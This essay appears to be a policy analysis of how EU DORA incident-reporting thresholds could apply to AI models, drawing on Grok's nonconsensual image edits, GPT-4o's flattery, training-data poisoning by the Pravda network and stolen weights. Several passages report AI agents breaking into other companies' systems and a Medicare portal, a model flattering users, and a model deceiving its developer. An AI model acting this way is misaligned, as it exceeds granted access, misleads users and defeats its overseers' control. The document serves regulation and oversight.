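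Regulators mostly avoided the question by investigating the product as a whole. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons in *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a case on 12 January because of "widespread reports" about Grok. The case was still open in October, when Ofcom narrowed it to illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

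The EU's case began two weeks after the British one and concerns whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). By the time it began, X had sent the Commission three yearly risk reports on its service, none of which mentioned Grok, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission had still not decided the case in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. In June, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) had already found that X and xAI had broken privacy law and had launched the image tool without proper safeguards.

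An incident report might have come too late to help. xAI had signed the Code's chapter on safety and security, according to AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated*. Under the Code, signatories must report a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights within 15 days. The Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems would count such a breach only if it happened on a large scale. Under that reading, the duty to report would depend on whether the altered photos were counted together, since three million would surely qualify but a single one would not. If xAI became aware of the problem on 1 January, its report was due by 16 January, eight days after X first restricted the feature. DORA's monthly check for recurring incidents could have come even later, because a check on 1 January would have covered only one day of the surge and the next would have been in February.

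### What "same root cause" means for a model

DORA groups incidents by their apparent root cause. In a bank, that is typically something an engineer can identify, such as a faulty update or an overloaded server. What counts as a root cause is less obvious when a model produces harmful output while working as it always does. Gomez and colleagues distinguish technical, capability and contextual causes, each with its own time window. Grok's case has at least three possible root causes.

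One possible shared cause is the model's weights. The same model produced all the pictures of undressed people, but it also produced the Nazi and Islamic State propaganda that Bouchaud found in the same sample. If shared weights were enough to group harms together, all of a model's failures would count as one incident. The group would also split whenever the provider released an update. A provider that retrains its model every month could argue that January's failures and February's have different causes, even if users see no difference.

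Another is the capability, in this case realistic editing of photos of people. Many image models have it, so this definition would group Grok's pictures with those from every "nudify" website. That is useful to an authority that wants to know how common such abuse is, but not to a provider, which cannot see its competitors' output.

The third is the missing safeguard, which is close to how the Canadian commissioner described the problem. This suggests a practical test, in which two harmful outputs belong to the same incident if one reasonable fix would have prevented both. By this test, the pictures on X and those from Grok's app are one incident, and the propaganda is another. AI Forensics points out that the Digital Services Act covers X but not Grok's app or website. An authority that enforced only that Act would therefore miss the part of the incident that involved the app.

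This definition is weak because a company can describe the missing safeguard as narrowly as it likes. Conger and colleagues found that after X introduced restrictions, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The leotard images are a new incident if the missing safeguard was a bikini filter, but part of the old one if it was a block on sexualising real people without their consent. A rule would have to describe the safeguard by the harm it should prevent, which would make these images part of the old incident.

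Even this test is hard to apply to other failures. OpenAI traced the flattery in GPT-4o to several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone, so it had no single cause. With the wrong drug answers, nobody may be able to tell whether two errors about different medicines have anything in common inside the model. The provider could then group the errors by what it can observe, for example by putting together all wrong answers about whether two drugs are safe to take together. This method ignores causes, but different companies would form the same groups.

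DORA's other condition, two incidents within six months, excludes nothing here. A large chatbot would meet it within seconds.

### Harms that never start or stop

Grouping works for the Grok images because the surge was abrupt, but it works badly for the drug answers. In the earlier example, 40,000 people a month got a wrong answer, and ten went to hospital who otherwise would not have gone. Gomez and colleagues introduced the term "standing condition" for this kind of continuing harm, which occurs at a low rate across a large population and has no clear start or end. They stress that it differs from a hazard in the OECD's sense because the harm is already happening.

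A threshold designed for events produces either too few reports or too many in such a case. If the provider assesses each conversation separately, almost none is serious enough, or clearly enough linked to the model, to be reported. If it adds the conversations together, they exceed the threshold every month, and the authority soon stops reading the reports, so it will not notice if the errors double.

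Gomez and colleagues found that their own criteria for cross-border spread are always met when a harm is continuous and worldwide. They concluded that the useful signal is an abnormal change in the harm's rate, severity or distribution, rather than its presence.

### Tolerance limits

Their proposal is to set a tolerance limit in advance and require a report when the harm exceeds it. It has three steps, and the order matters:

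1. Providers and authorities agree on categories of harm, so that one company's figures mean the same as another's.
2. Providers measure each category continuously. What they have published so far are one-off studies.
3. Authorities set limits. A provider might have to report a sudden spike above the baseline, a smaller rise that lasts for some defined period, or the crossing of a fixed level in a particular category.

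If limits came first, Gomez and colleagues warn, each developer would in effect choose its own baseline.

The idea of measuring ongoing harm against a baseline comes from finance. Banks expect some fraud every day, so they compare their losses with a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England requires firms to set "impact tolerances", the points at which disruption to important services becomes intolerable. Firms express these at least partly as a length of time, such as how many hours customers can go without being able to make payments.

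The fraud limit is relative to the bank's own past, while an impact tolerance is a ceiling that does not depend on the firm's past performance. The precedents are also easier cases than AI. Stolen money is missing from somebody's account and the customer usually complains, while a disruption to payments has an end. A false belief that someone picked up from a chatbot causes no such visible loss, usually prompts no complaint, and has no clear end.

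### How large a rise has to be

A limit has to be far enough above the baseline that ordinary chance rarely crosses it. The usual method comes from factories, where Walter Shewhart, an American engineer, introduced it in the 1920s. When cases are rare and independent of one another, the standard deviation of the count, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is about the square root of the expected count. The limit is normally three standard deviations above what one expects:

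limit = expected cases + 3 × √(expected cases)

A baseline of 700 cases per million conversations is close to the rate of severe potential to distort beliefs that Anthropic's researchers found on Claude.ai. At that baseline, the standard deviation for a million conversations is √700, or about 26, and the limit is about 779. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, the provider expects only seven cases, and the limit is about 15.

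| Conversations checked | Expected cases | Limit | Rise needed to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | 15 | 113% |
| 100,000 | 70 | 95 | 36% |
| 1 million | 700 | 779 | 11% |
| 10 million | 7,000 | 7,251 | 4% |

A provider that checks a million conversations can notice a rise of 11%, while one that checks 10,000 will notice only if the rate more than doubles. These figures are slightly optimistic, because a rise that only just reaches the limit will still be missed about half the time. A single check has a 95% chance of catching the rise only if the rate goes up by about 18% in the large sample, or slightly more than trebles in the small one.

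A small company can wait for more data, but at 10,000 conversations a day it takes 100 days to reach a million, which is too slow for a fault like GPT-4o's flattery.

False alarms are manageable if there are few categories. With the sample of one million, the measurement for one category would exceed the limit by chance in about one of every 650 checks, or about once every 21 months if the provider checks daily. With 50 categories, there would be about 28 false alarms a year. A regulator could let the provider repeat the measurement the next day before reporting.

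The square-root rule also assumes that counts vary only by chance, but people ask about different things at weekends, during exams and after frightening news. Suppose the underlying rate normally varies with a standard deviation of 10%. The limit for a million conversations then rises from 779 to about 924, which takes a 32% rise to reach. Checking more conversations helps little, because it reduces only the chance variation.

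The classifier that finds the cases also adds noise. The one in the previous section caught 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everything else. Per million conversations, it would flag about 630 real cases and 1,000 false ones, so the real rate would have to rise by 19% instead of 11% to stand out from random variation. An improved classifier that caught more real cases would make the number of flagged cases jump even if nothing had changed for users. To distinguish that jump from a real increase, the provider would need to run the old version alongside the new one for a while.

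This method works least well for the most severe harms, because they are the rarest. If one conversation in a million led to a hospital stay, a provider would need 700 million conversations to detect an 11% rise in that rate. For deaths and serious injuries, a threshold of one suspected case is simpler and much faster.

### Moving baselines and stable rates

A provider has to decide what "normal" means, and it is tempting to use last month. The baseline then stays up to date as the product and its users change. But a harm that grows slowly takes its baseline up with it. If the rate rises by 3% a month, each month looks almost the same as the one before:

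| Month | Cases per million | Compared with the month before | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | – | – |
| 4 | 788 | +3% | +13% |
| 12 | 998 | +3% | +43% |
| 24 | 1,423 | +3% | +103% |

If the provider samples a million conversations and recalculates the baseline every month, growth of 3% a month would probably never cause a report, although the harm would double in two years. If the provider kept the original baseline of 700, the expected count would pass the limit in the fourth month. A baseline averaged over the past 12 months would catch this growth but would still miss growth of 1% a month. Slow growth is a realistic worry, given the rise over a year in the Anthropic study.

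A fixed baseline goes out of date when the users change, for instance when a chatbot adds a voice mode that attracts lonelier people. The provider should then be able to change the baseline, but it should have to tell the authority why. Otherwise it could dismiss any rise by saying that its users have changed.

Neither kind of baseline helps if the rate was too high from the beginning. If one chatbot has 200 cases per million and another has 2,000, the first provider must report when its count reaches 243, but the second reports nothing as long as its rate stays the same. The first provider could reasonably consider this unfair, because the second's product has ten times as many cases per million.

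For this reason, a limit on change also needs a ceiling, which would be closer to the Bank of England's tolerances than to fraud monitoring. Statistics cannot determine the ceiling, because what is tolerable depends on what a case is and on what would happen to the same people without the chatbot. A regulator could start by requiring each provider to state and defend a ceiling, though providers would no doubt choose high ones.

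A ceiling could bring back the problem of the permanent report, because a model might exceed it for years. To avoid this, the rule could require one report when the rate crosses the ceiling, and another only if the rate rises by some further amount or falls back below the ceiling. The authority would have an open case in between, so it would not need monthly reports.

Tolerance limits would have caught the Grok images at once, because the number of images rose to 14 times its previous level, more than any sensible limit would have allowed. They would have missed the flattery in the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI had no test for it among those it used to decide on a release. The company had tested the update and tried it on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Tolerance limits work only for harms that a provider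 already measures, so the first case of any new kind of harm will get past this system.

### Evidence from complaints

A rate can also stay level while the harm shifts from one group to another. For example, 700 cases per million could include 35 children one year and 140 the next, a change most people would want to know about. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu, Raji and Recht, 2025) presents a method for finding such shifts that needs no access to a provider's logs, only reports from people who believe that a system harmed them. Because one report proves very little, the method tests whether some group appears among the reports more often than its share of all users would explain.

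The test runs continuously as reports arrive. In a simplified example, 15% of the people who ask a chatbot about medicines are over 75. The authority wants to know whether this group is harmed disproportionately, for example by accounting for 30% of reports, twice its share of users. The score starts at 1. Each report from someone over 75 multiplies it by 2 (30/15), and each report from anyone else multiplies it by about 0.82 (70/85). If people over 75 send no more than their share of reports, the score has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however often the authority checks it. If the authority monitors ten groups this way, the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%.

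If 14 of the first 34 reports come from people over 75, the score is about 337, and the authority already has good reason to investigate. Checking this test more often does not produce more false alarms, as it would with a control limit.

Dai and colleagues tried their method on data about mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects. In both, it found groups that researchers already knew to be at greater risk, using only a fraction of the data that had first revealed them. The vaccine case is the closest precedent. A related paper, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), observes that in the American system for reporting vaccine reactions, no individual report is the event of concern. Many other systems collect complaints without combining them, and these appear to have achieved little beyond the individual cases.

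The main difficulty is that people differ in how readily they report harm. In the example, people over 75 sent 41% of the reports, about 2.7 times their share of users. If they report a given harm twice as readily as the average user, they are still harmed more than average, but if they report it three times as readily, they may be harmed less. Dai and colleagues set out the assumptions about reporting that are needed to infer harm from the results, but nobody has measured how readily chatbot users report harm.

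The method also compares groups with one another, so it will miss a harm that affects all of them equally. And it depends on people knowing they have something to report. The women whose photos Grok altered could see the result under their own posts, but a patient who got a wrong answer about a drug may never connect it with the illness that followed.

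## Data loss, cost, publicity, geography and critical services applied to models

The client and duration thresholds both work poorly for the wrong drug answers, but DORA has five more criteria. Most of them use something a bank can look up, such as its own costs, as a proxy for a harm that is harder to measure. This works as long as the proxy rises and falls with the harm, but with general-purpose models it often doesn't.

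### Leaked conversations, stolen weights and corrupted training data

DORA's data-loss criterion covers the availability, authenticity, integrity and confidentiality of data. Data loss is a fair proxy for harm in finance because a bank's records are a large part of what its clients pay for, and clients suffer more or less directly if somebody alters an account balance or publishes a client list.

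Data-loss thresholds can be applied to AI almost unchanged, because leaks of user data have little to do with the model. In 2026 security researchers got into an exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which software uses to prove its identity. The researchers meant no harm, so DORA's special route for malicious intrusions would not apply. But the data had reached unauthorised people, and if that put Moltbook in breach of data protection law, as seems likely, the leak would meet the ordinary data-loss threshold.

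Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm from this leak at 2 to 3 on their five-level scale, and the potential harm had criminals used the tokens at 4 to 5. DORA's criterion has no such scale. It treats a leak of 500 conversations about suicide and a leak of 500 recipes as losses of confidentiality that differ only in their effect on the company's business or compliance. A version for chatbots should take account of what the conversations contain. It would also overlap with EU law that already requires companies to report breaches of personal data. The European Commission left that duty unchanged in the DORA standards.

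Stolen weights also fit the wording, since they are confidential data and losing them would clearly harm the provider's business objectives. The danger to the public, though, is that the thieves can run a copy of the model without the provider's filters or monitoring, and the provider cannot switch it off. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the same problem for models whose developers publish the weights. Once someone has downloaded such a model, the developer cannot centrally observe its use or retract it. Theft of weights therefore needs its own entry in a list of triggers, arguably one that applies before anyone is hurt. That entry would mean little for a provider that publishes its weights.

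Corrupted training data is harder to classify as data loss. An intruder who changes files on a provider's servers clearly causes a loss of integrity, which the Commission describes as "non-authorised modification of data". But an attacker can also corrupt training data without breaking in. The Pravda network, a group of more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence, published pro-Kremlin disinformation for AI companies to collect as training data. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found that ten major chatbots repeated the network's narratives 33% of the time, presumably when asked about those subjects.

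In that case, the providers collected false web pages exactly as the network had published them, so nobody modified the providers' data. DORA's test of authenticity, whether an incident has "compromised the trustworthiness of the source", comes closer, but these sources were never trustworthy. A rule for models would have to cover data that somebody planted to change a model's behaviour, whether or not anyone broke in. Providers might still miss such data. Gomez and colleagues point out that intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian campaigns without using data from the AI systems.

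Under DORA's wording, a chatbot's false answer is not itself a loss of data integrity. A chatbot that gives wrong information about two medicines has produced inaccurate data in the everyday sense, but the answer is new, so there was no correct record for the chatbot to alter. The medical reference works it learned from are as accurate as before.

The line is less clear for an AI agent that can edit files. Suppose a hospital's assistant wrongly changes the dose in a patient's record from 5 to 50 milligrams. The result for the patient is the same as if a hacker had done it. Whether the change was "non-authorised" depends on whether the hospital authorised the assistant to edit records in general or only to make correct edits. A sensible rule would count any change that the responsible person did not intend.

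Counting all false output as a loss of "integrity" would be a mistake, because every large chatbot would meet the criterion many times a minute and it would no longer distinguish serious incidents from routine errors. The data loss criterion can be applied to models with these changes, but false answers need a test based on how much harm they do and how common they are.

### The provider's costs and other people's losses

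Under Article 7 of the DORA standards, only the firm's own costs count toward the 100,000-euro economic threshold. These include compensation and stolen funds for which the firm is liable, so they cover much of what customers lose.

Even in finance, few incidents seem to be classified as major because of their cost. In their *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), the European Supervisory Authorities found that firms reported no costs for almost 40% of major incidents and less than 1,000 euros for about another 10%. For a further 15%, firms left the field blank. Some of the reported figures are probably too low, since staff time spent on an incident should count as a cost. Still, at least half of the incidents must have been classified as major for some other reason.

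Most of the financial loss caused by a general-purpose model falls on people and organisations other than the provider. In the running example, ten more people go to hospital each month than otherwise would. If each stay costs 5,000 euros, hospitals, insurers and patients lose 50,000 euros a month. The provider loses nothing unless somebody connects an illness with the chatbot and makes a claim.

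A model provider's costs begin when it investigates the problem. Staff overtime, forensic work and legal advice all count under Article 7, so a provider that spent 120,000 euros finding out whether its chatbot had put people in hospital would exceed the threshold, while one that never investigated would have no costs to count. A bank can avoid less of the cost by not investigating, because it has to repair a broken payment system anyway.

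The best evidence on what a company-centred test misses comes from American securities law, which requires listed companies to tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies had told investors before and after each one. The companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk in 67% of cases involving system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but in 2% of cases involving harms to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

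Two Google incidents from November 2024 illustrate the gap. The Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a kind of risk that Google's parent company had disclosed. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, and the parent company disclosed no such risk before or afterwards. Similarly, 42% of fraud incidents went undisclosed. In most of these, someone misused the AI system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook, and the victims lost money.

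Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for harms to society it was still 96% from 2024 onwards. The study is an imperfect test of a cost threshold. A loss has to be far larger than 100,000 euros to matter to an investor in Google, and Allmendinger and colleagues observed what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost. They also had to leave out private companies, including OpenAI. But the harms missing from the filings are mostly those for which no particular person can claim money from the company, and a threshold based on the provider's own costs would miss them for the same reason.

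The obvious alternative is to count what outsiders lose. California already does this at the extreme, with its figure of one billion dollars in property damage, which is thousands of times higher than DORA's. A regulator could choose something in between, but somebody would have to measure the loss, and each candidate sees only part of it:

- **Deployers** know their own losses. A software firm whose AI coding agent deleted a customer database can say what the recovery cost, but it may prefer not to.
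- **Police and consumer agencies** receive complaints from victims. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) uses complaints to the FBI about fraud involving synthetic media, and warns that many victims never report and that older figures mix voice-clone scams with other fraud. It treats the data as evidence that losses are growing, not of how large they are.
- **Courts** eventually put a figure on some losses, years too late for a reporting deadline.
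- **The provider** can multiply an estimated number of cases by an average cost, but only for harms it already knows how to count.

A workable rule might require the provider to add up the losses others have told it about and to report when the total passes a set sum within a set period. Without a time limit, any continuing harm would eventually become reportable, however slight. At 50,000 euros a month, for example, the hospital costs would pass 100,000 euros in the third month and reach 600,000 euros in a year.

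Financial loss should be only one way to meet a reporting threshold. Gomez and colleagues considered a separate economic criterion but dropped it because it would exclude non-financial harm. They treat financial loss as one of several categories of harm, which seems right. The provider's own costs don't work as a criterion for AI, and third-party loss can replace them only where the harm is to money or property.

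### Publicity and the press

One article is enough to meet DORA's reputational threshold. One reason for this in banking is that publicity can cause harm as well as indicate it. If customers read that a bank has lost track of deposits, they may withdraw their money, and the supervisor wants to know before withdrawals begin. Bad press can also be rare enough to be informative, as reputation played a part in only about 16% of the major incidents in 2025.

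Publicity generally shows that a failure was interesting, and failures of famous models nearly always are. A chatbot that miscounts the letters in a word may get more coverage than one that misjudges a dose. Coverage seldom makes a failure worse, although attention to Grok's altered photos encouraged more people to make them. By December 2026, the OECD's monitor listed about 19,500 incidents and hazards from the news. Its methodology page gives two different figures for daily detections, which put the rate between 10 and 30. Some entries don't describe failures, such as one for 1 December about warnings that advanced AI could cause a global collapse in asset prices.

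DORA's alternative test, repeated complaints from different clients, would be no more selective, because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users gets repeated complaints about many different things every day.

Harms that get no press coverage are the bigger problem, and the public incident databases give an idea of how many there are. These databases depend almost entirely on journalism. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combined three of them into a collection of 9,705 articles, all from publicly available news. When Agarwal and Nene examined the AI Incident Database in May 2024, its most frequent sources were the Guardian, the Verge and the New York Times, and seven names, one of them "Anonymous", accounted for 70% of the incidents.

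The pool of contributors has grown since then. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 123 named contributors. But the contents of the AI Incident Database still depend on where people look. It added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, and one of its editors (AI Incident Database, 2026) explained that many of the additions came from searching for cases missed earlier, especially in non-English media. The editor had concentrated on south-eastern Europe.

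Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a case must pass to enter an incident database. The harm must be detectable, somebody must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must survive, the record must reach someone who will report it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition of an incident. If each filter let through half the cases that reached it, one in 64 would enter the database. The real shares are unknown and differ greatly between harms. A shocking reply from an American chatbot that spreads on social media passes easily. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never appear. The drug answers mostly fail at the second filter, because the patients do not know that AI was involved.

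The same paper tried to measure the gap for one kind of harm, conversations in which a chatbot encourages American users to harm or kill themselves or fails to discourage them. For 2025, it found six cases involving individual people in the AI Incident Database and three in the OECD's monitor. It estimated from published usage figures that about four million such conversations took place that year.

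The two figures are not quite comparable, because most of the recorded cases involve people who were physically harmed, while the estimate counts bad replies, many of which presumably harmed nobody. The estimate is also probably too high, because its share of bad replies comes from OpenAI's deliberately difficult test conversations. But even if it is a hundred times too high, there would still be 40,000 bad conversations, compared with fewer than ten recorded cases.

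Slow harms are especially easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that growing dependence on a chatbot or chronic emotional trouble rarely produces a distinct event that anyone, including a journalist, could report.

Press attention also changes over time. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, more incidents get reported when public interest in AI is higher, and coverage of individual failures may shrink as they become routine. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media coverage into 14 themes and finds that some are taking up a growing share. Under a publicity threshold, the same kind of failure could be reportable one year and not the next because the press had lost interest.

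Publicity therefore does not work as a reporting threshold for models, but it can still alert providers to possible incidents. The EU's Code of Practice already has providers review media reports for signs of serious incidents, and a story about a chatbot's advice is a good reason for a provider to search its logs. Whether the provider then has to report should depend on what it finds in them.

### Two countries or several authorities

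DORA's geographical threshold is an impact in two or more Member States. The European Commission explains that the criterion covers only cross-border effects because the other criteria already capture effects within one country. The threshold helps supervisors distinguish between incidents because many financial incidents affect only one country. According to the ESAs, about a third of major incidents in 2025 had a cross-border impact, and about 8% affected more than ten countries.

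For a model that people use worldwide, knowing that an incident affected at least two countries gives the supervisor almost no information. Only about 18% of ChatGPT's users are in the United States, according to a figure that Mengesha and colleagues cite, and the rest are spread over many other countries. Suppose a chatbot's European users are divided evenly among ten Member States and a rare failure affects users at random. The chance that the victims are in at least two countries is 90% with two victims and 99% with three. The criterion would therefore do little more than separate incidents with one victim from those with several, which a count of victims already does.

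Some failures stay in one country. A model may give bad answers only in Hungarian, or a fault may affect only the assistant of a national pharmacy chain. These failures can be as serious as one that has minor effects in 40 countries. Being concentrated in one country can even make a failure worse, for instance if a chatbot gives the wrong polling date the day before that country's election.

Gomez and colleagues instead ask whether containing the incident requires international coordination. They consider how the harm spreads, how fast, to which jurisdictions, and whether anyone can contain it. They also see a reason for coordination when a country lacks the capacity or information to respond alone.

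The test is more useful than a count of countries. The wrong drug answers reach patients everywhere, but the provider can correct the model for all of them with one update, so one authority may be enough. If thieves put copies of a model's weights on servers in five countries, no single authority can have them all removed. A single authority also can't have a dangerous flaw fixed in every copy of a model whose weights anyone can download.

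xAI could have stopped the Grok images everywhere with one change to its product, so containment did not strictly need more than one authority. But the company restricted the feature in steps, and regulators in several countries opened cases or blocked the service. The need for coordination depended on how the provider behaved, which nobody can know on the first day, and a provider is an unreliable judge of whether it needs outside help. The rule could instead rely on facts, such as whether copies of the model are outside the provider's control, whether companies in other countries have to install a fix themselves, and whether harm continues after the provider's own fix. The provider would have to check these again with each update to its report.

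Even with these changes, the question is more useful for deciding who should receive a report than whether the provider should send one. DORA separates these decisions, with a different article of the standards covering which other national authorities need to know about a major incident, based on whether its cause lies in another Member State or its impact there is significant. That article applies better to models than the two-country threshold does. It is less necessary within the EU, because the AI Office supervises the most capable models for all Member States, but it matters for authorities outside the EU and for those in other fields, such as medicines regulators.

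### Critical services and what a provider can see

DORA's other thresholds matter only if an incident meets its critical-service condition. Banks can easily tell whether an incident does, because they know which of their services need authorisation and DORA requires them to know which systems support their important functions.

The provider of a general-purpose model often cannot tell whether a critical service is using it. A school planning a football tournament and a hospital scheduling operations could send the same request to turn a list of names into a timetable, and the provider may see only that it came from a software firm. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, in the AI Act's terms, that model providers generally have more technical expertise, while the companies that build and deploy systems better understand the setting and the uses. Sidhu and colleagues add that signs of an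 incident may be scattered among cloud companies, software developers and the applications that pass on a model's output, so that no one organisation sees them all. If the model's weights can be downloaded, the provider may not know who the users are.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides the information needed after a model's release into three kinds: where people have integrated the model and how much they use it, what happens inside each application, and what impacts and incidents follow. A provider that sells access to its model has some of the first kind, less of the second and little of the third. Gomez and colleagues argue that the developer can see a dangerous output but cannot tell whether it harmed anyone, while those who could assess the harm never see the output. Better monitoring by the provider alone would not be enough to link outputs to harm.

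A regulator that wants a gate for models could base it on use, capability or risk domain.

| Gate | What the provider must know | Do the wrong drug answers pass? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use: the model supports a critical service | What each customer does with the model | Only if actual use counts, not just the declared purpose | The provider often cannot find out |
| Capability: training took more than a set amount of computing | Its own training records | Yes, if the model is large enough | It does not distinguish one incident from another |
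| Risk domain: the incident involves a listed danger, such as biological weapons | What the model did | No, under the usual lists | It excludes every harm that is not on the list |

A gate based on use is the closest to DORA's. It could rely on declared purposes, with hospitals, banks and power companies telling the provider when they build a model into something important. That would help with business customers but would miss much of the public's use, including most health advice from chatbots. In a December 2025 survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite, 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information. About 72% of those adults had used ChatGPT, and only 15% had used a product from a healthcare provider. A gate based on actual use would always be open, because people ask mass-market chatbots about something critical every day.

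Gomez and colleagues left the affected sector out of their criteria because a severe incident deserves the same response in any sector. Their framework is for deciding when countries should coordinate, but the same reasoning suits a duty to report. A patient's death is equally severe whether the patient followed a general chatbot's advice or the hospital used a certified product.

Capability is much easier to check. The EU and California already decide which companies have reporting duties by the amount of computing used to train their models, and a provider can look that figure up. But the figure stays the same whatever goes wrong, so it can determine who has to report but not which incidents they have to report. If it were the only threshold, a bad poem from a model above the line would be as reportable as help with a nerve agent, while a prescription error by a clinic's small model would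 not be reportable even if it killed someone.

A gate based on risk domain does distinguish between incidents, and it relies on information a provider can see. The Code of Practice specifies four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control. A provider that finds instructions for making a nerve agent in its model's output can assign the incident to the first domain without knowing who asked for them or why.

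An incident's domain is not enough to decide whether it should be reported. Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. The plot was clearly within the weapons domain, but the result was "discard" because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved and the suspect already knew some toxicology. When a model gives wrong advice about common medicines, its role is clear, but the subject is in none of the four domains. A regulator could add health, self-harm and fraud to the list, but new kinds of harm would always fall outside it. A listed domain works better as a reason to report an incident sooner than as a condition for reporting it.

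Requiring that an incident affect a critical service therefore works well for deployers but not for providers. The AI Act does not need this requirement because it relies on the severity of the harm. A hospital knows that its scheduling system is critical, just as a bank knows that its payment system is. Banks also already report failures that start with third parties, such as suppliers or other financial firms, which accounted for almost a third of major financial-sector incidents in 2025. A pharmacy chain whose assistant is not a high-risk system appears to have no similar duty under the AI Act, even though it is the company most likely to hear from the patient.

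## Dangerous events that have not yet harmed anyone

DORA's criteria mostly measure damage to clients, services or money. They don't help decide whether to report an event whose damage, if any, will come later, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model giving a stranger real help with a nerve agent. Until recently such events were mostly hypothetical. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, broke into another company's systems, took over a wiki and may have tried to attack a software registry. None of these events is known to have injured anyone, and it is still unclear whether OpenAI had to report them.

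### Three premises for reporting before harm

Gomez and colleagues argue that an event should reach the authorities before it causes harm if three things are true together:

- there is little time left to intervene;
- severe and irreversible harm is likely unless somebody acts;
- no single actor can see both the event and the harm that follows from it.

In the framework, this reasoning applies to a narrow group of events: a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, its weights leave the provider's control, or the developer loses control of the model itself. Each leads straight to escalation, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm.

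Reporting a dangerous event before it harms anyone can help prevent that harm only if the authority has time to act. Suppose thieves need 60 days to turn stolen model weights into a working attack. If the provider discovers the theft after ten days and reports it five days later, the authority has 45 days to warn likely targets. If the rules require a report only after someone is injured, the authority has no time to warn them before the attack. If the thieves need only two days, even the earlier report comes too late to stop the first attack and can only help prevent later ones.

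Companies have also been slow to disclose incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an OpenAI agent had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, and that it did so by writing to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Delays like these could use up most of a 60-day window.

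It is much harder to show that severe harm is likely. Most people who get a dangerous answer from a chatbot will never build a weapon, and many are students, novelists or people testing its safety filters. People who steal a model's weights may only want to sell them. Read strictly, the premise that severe harm is likely would therefore exclude most of the events it is meant to cover.

An event that has harmed no one can still be worth reporting if it has a small chance of leading to a very large loss. Suppose a report costs the provider and the authority 20,000 euros in staff time, and the event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a disaster that costs 10 billion euros. The expected loss is one million euros, so the report is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 2%. If the chance is 1 in a million, the expected loss is only 10,000 euros, and the report would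 not be worth its cost even if it were certain to prevent the disaster. Nobody knows which probability is closer for a given dangerous answer from a model. It therefore makes sense for a regulator to decide in advance which kinds of event must be reported, so that providers do not have to guess the odds during a crisis.

The premise about visibility holds well for weapons and stolen weights, because the provider can see the dangerous answer or the theft but not the victims. It holds less well when a model deceives its own developer, because the developer may be able to see everything that happened. Deception is still worth reporting because nobody outside the company can see it.

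Together, the three premises justify fewer reports than the list requires. A developer might lose control of a model for an hour, suffer little damage and understand exactly what went wrong. An authority would still want to know, because the next model may be more capable. Such a report would serve learning and early warning, so it is less urgent than a report of stolen weights.

### Smallpox, near collisions and break-ins

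The clearest precedent comes from public health. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, countries must notify the organisation of even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new type of human influenza. This is because an outbreak may follow, and by the time many people are ill, it may be too late to contain it.

The comparison with AI is imperfect in two ways. A person with smallpox has already been harmed, so the rule mainly removes the need for a minimum number of cases, not the need for harm. Smallpox can also be confirmed in a laboratory, while no test can establish that a developer has "lost control" of a model. A list of notifiable events reduces disputes about what to report only if people can agree on whether a listed event has occurred.

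Aviation rules go further, since they cover events in which nobody was hurt. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, requires countries to investigate near misses without assigning blame. If two airliners pass too close to each other, investigators can examine radar data and recordings, even if the passengers noticed nothing. Such events are also rare enough to investigate one at a time, whereas a widely used chatbot may give hundreds of wrong answers about drugs in a single morning.

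The precedent closest to computing is DORA's special route for malicious intrusions, which applies even without proof that data was lost. But DORA places the reporting duty on the firm that was broken into, and none on the company whose software carried out the intrusion. Lawyers could also dispute whether an intrusion was "malicious" if an AI agent broke into a bank while looking for the answers to a test.

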